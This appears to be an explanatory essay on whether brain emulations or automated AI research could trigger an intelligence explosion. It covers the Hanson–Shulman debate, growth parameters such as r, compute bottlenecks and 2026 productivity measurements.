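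Chalmers doubts that emulation leads directly to greater intelligence. He calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make smarter ones. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them smarter. Emulation isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation of an engineer only makes it a more exact copy of the same engineer.

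Making the copy smarter would require altering a brain that nobody understands. In a 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that the brain is "not end-user modifiable", since nobody can replace a faulty part with a better one. He had warned earlier that uploads who seemed fine at first might all slowly go insane in the same way.

Uploads would at least make the brain easier to study. Researchers could record every neuron in a working upload, change one thing in a copy, and give the original and the copy the same problem. Chalmers thinks the results might help them build a smarter AI of some other kind. Shulman challenged Hanson with this possibility, asking whether someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as a human, would really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month.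 The studying alone would require about 110,000 times human speed, and at five times human speed it would take twenty years.

Smarter designers might also run into diminishing returns. Good's argument depends on each gain in intelligence producing a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to produce a mind only about 21% more intelligent than the original.

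### Hanson and Shulman on who would pull ahead

Hanson and Shulman debated this loop in November 2008. Both expected uploads to become much cheaper soon after the first ones worked, but they disagreed about how far ahead the first project could get.

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) describes a race to emulate a human brain, which dozens of groups join once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most of them fail within a decade. When one succeeds, its closest rival is probably within about a year of it, because there are few very different ways to emulate a brain. The leader then looks for shortcuts that leave the upload sane. Hanson expected these to cut costs quite easily by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find. The leader starts selling uploads when they cost much less than the wages of some profession, and the world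 economy speeds up to a new rate of growth. The winners might make trillions, but secrets leak, and Hanson did not see how one project could take over the world.

Carl Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that a few thousand engineers of mixed ability would already be making good progress on uploads by the time an upload cost less than an engineer. The project could then stop hiring and copy its best people instead. With a large share of a nation's server farms, it could run millions of these copies. He expected a government to take over any private company that reached this point.

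Shulman described the loop with three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the total number of researcher-years spent on improving the design. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of uploads that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. The project gains knowledge at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

He concluded that if progress was steady on a given amount of hardware, ten times as much hardware would cause an immediate explosion. But in this equation, ten times the hardware only makes everything happen ten times as fast. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how efficiency rises with knowledge. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals on any amount of hardware. If it rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last.

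Hanson objected that a project's own uploads aren't really cheap for it to use, because it could have rented out every upload it assigns to research. Yudkowsky answered that the leading project still pays less for researchers than its rivals do. Shulman added that the leader's money buys far more research, because only the leader knows how to make cheap uploads. The economist James Miller replied that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that this would work only if lenders could rely on being repaid and no government seized the technology.

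Hanson is right about the accounting, but his argument works only if the leader is willing to rent uploads to rivals who would use them to catch up. A leader that refuses keeps its advantage for as long as the design stays secret, which Hanson guesses might be a year. What it could do in that year depends on how much compute each upload needs. With two million H100s, it could run a hundred detailed uploads, which would supply as many hours of thought as 500 engineers. To run a million copies on the same chips, it would need uploads that used 10,000 times less compute.

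Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make uploads even a thousand times cheaper without understanding how they worked. He added that anyone who could do that without driving the uploads insane could also make them smarter. He thought Hanson's scenario was "more of the same but faster" without such improvements. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove a lot without understanding the rest.

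In the 2011 debate, Hanson said uploads could arrive suddenly because an emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as the person. If computing is already cheap when a project gets it right, that project can run a great many uploads at once, and Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that the economic shock could then be concentrated in one place. He thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive then. The shock would be harder to prepare for if the last missing piece were the model of how brain cells work, since nobody can predict when scientists will complete it. If the last piece were an affordable scanner, many groups would see it coming and could share the cost.

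A shock of this kind would not show that an uploaded mind can make technological leaps. Humans would have invented the emulation, and the economy would gain many skilled workers, as it would if millions of engineers arrived from abroad. Anything the uploads invented would come later. If the number of new motor designs tripled the year after uploads went on sale, the most likely explanation would be that more engineers were designing motors.

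### When each round is quicker than the last

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on the software doubles. Without new hardware, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

A worked example about AI systems applies equally to uploads. In it, one upload makes one improvement a month, and two improvements double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two uploads. The pace after that depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

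| Uploads at work | Improvements needed, tripling each round | Months taken | Improvements needed, rising by half each round | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling needs m times as much research as the last, r is ln 2 / ln m. When the research needed triples each round, r is about 0.63 and each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. When it rises by 50% each round, r is about 1.7 and each round takes 0.75 times as long. All the rounds would then finish within eight months if nothing else slowed them down. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of uploads grows faster than the difficulty.

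Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet density doubled about 20 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for the cost of computing. Chips did not cause an explosion because a better chip, unlike an upload, could not work as a researcher at the company that made it.

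Most of the economy looks much less promising. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years, which implies an r of about 0.4.

Eth and Davidson's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic problems. Allowing for improvements that these figures miss, they think r for today's AI software might be between 1 and 4. But the researchers behind that progress had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing.

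*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a single r hides the distinction between capability and efficiency. Using a single r implies that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion: AI must learn to do new research tasks fast enough, and it must become cheaper fast enough at the tasks it can already do. The return must exceed 1 for each condition, and he estimates it at 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both estimates are very uncertain, and an explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

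An upload could do every research task that its original could, so only the second condition would matter for uploads. Tadepalli's estimate for AI puts that condition almost exactly on the borderline.

Nobody has measured r for emulation software. It could be high at first, if Hanson is right that early emulations will contain a lot of unnecessary detail. But a faithful upload has to store its synapses, which limits the savings. Suppose engineers compressed each synapse from 16 bytes to one and cut the arithmetic by the same factor. This is optimistic, because recording which neuron the synapse connects to takes about four bytes by itself. Even then, efficiency would double only four times. At five times human speed, an hour of the upload's thought would cost about $500 at mid-2020s prices, still more than the engineer's $200. To go further, the project would have to delete synapses or wait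 for cheaper memory.

### Three years of progress in one

AI software may have much more room to improve. Forethought estimated in August 2025 that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. For comparison, ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2.

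These estimates start from the same imagined company as Forethought's figures on the parallel penalty, with 30 AIs for each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes the company's computing power stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. It also assumes software has produced half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. Deploying the AIs initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software can then improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, compared with just over one factor of ten from the four doublings in the upload example.

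Forethought reached its median of 1.2 for r through a series of judgements. It started from the 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. It then raised the figure to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. Next, it reduced the figure to 3 because researchers would have no extra chips for experiments, to 1.7 because they could no longer invent methods for ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because some of the easier software gains would already have been made before the loop began. Lowering the result of any one step by a fifth would bring r down to about 1. Forethought acknowledges "massive uncertainties" in its inputs and advises readers not to put much trust in the exact numbers.

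Even when r is well above 1, the parallel penalty and the shortage of chips for experiments make the acceleration gradual. Forethought calculates that at an r of 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles once.

Detailed uploads could not provide the same starting point. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 copies, which would require 600 million H100s and run at five times human speed instead of 30 times.

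*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the argument from AI to technology in general. They think AI could bring about something like a century of scientific and technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. If that continues after AI matches human researchers, the world's research effort would grow enormously within a few years.

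Making a century of progress in a decade would also require laboratories and factories to keep up with the uploads' thinking. Instant thought in the first stage of the drug programme for rentosertib would have saved little time overall. Running ten times as many programmes at once could produce ten times as many drugs each year, but would also need ten times as many patients and hospitals.

### Chips for experiments

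Finding better AI software also requires experiments, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, the gain from adding researchers depends on how easily their thinking can replace computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The table shows its effect when thinking and computing start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times as much thought | With unlimited thought |
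|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between thought and chips is near 0, adding thought without adding chips is like adding drivers without adding lorries, which moves no extra goods. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law when half the work speeds up. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1.

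*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimates, for leading AI companies, of how easily thought and computing can replace each other in research. In the main model, they replace each other easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to 0, meaning that extra thought can barely make up for a shortage of computing. The data were limited, and the choice between the models depends on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

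Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that limits on computing power and training time might not stop software progress from accelerating. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers could find more mistakes before an experiment starts and stop hopeless runs early. More efficient software reduces the computing power every experiment needs. Training a leading model can take months, but a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power.

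AI researchers seem to agree that fewer chips would slow them only moderately. Forethought reports interviews in which they guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would make their progress 40% slower. But few of them have faced such a cut, and a hundredfold increase in researchers would leave each one with a hundredth of the chips, which is a much larger cut than the one they considered.

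The shortage would be worse for uploads working on their own software, because every full test needs a second upload. Engineers can measure immediately whether a shortcut saves memory, but they have to run the altered upload and watch it to find out whether it still remembers and reasons like the original. At five times human speed, a month of its experience takes six days on 20,000 chips and costs about $5.8 million. Thinking faster would not shorten the test. Tests on small pieces of brain would be cheaper, but they could miss damage that shows up only in a whole person.

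### Measurements from 2026

Researchers can now look for signs of the loop in AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself without more chips or people. Each one-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using what companies report about their engineers, the paper estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this rough calculation, the loop was too weak in September 2026 to keep accelerating by itself, though it was getting stronger.

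Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get better at AI research without improving as much at anything else. Uploads could have the same problem. A project that made its uploads ten times cheaper to run could have ten times as many engineers on the same budget, but none of them would know more about bearings than before.

The loop can stay weak even when AI does much of the work. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only a third faster overall. Good coding is not enough either. The models in Epoch AI's invention test could write all the code they needed but still fell far short of the human method.

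Cunningham and colleagues report evidence for both sides of the argument about chips. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so software can improve a great deal. But past progress in algorithms depended on companies using more and more computing power, and shortages of electricity or money may slow that growth.

Uploads would compete with AI training and experiments for chips. In five months, 20,000 H100s could run one detailed upload, which would do about two years of an engineer's work. The same chips, running at 40% of their peak rate, could instead perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations of AI training, a hundred times what Forethought estimates a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. A company trying to speed up AI research would probably get more from the training.
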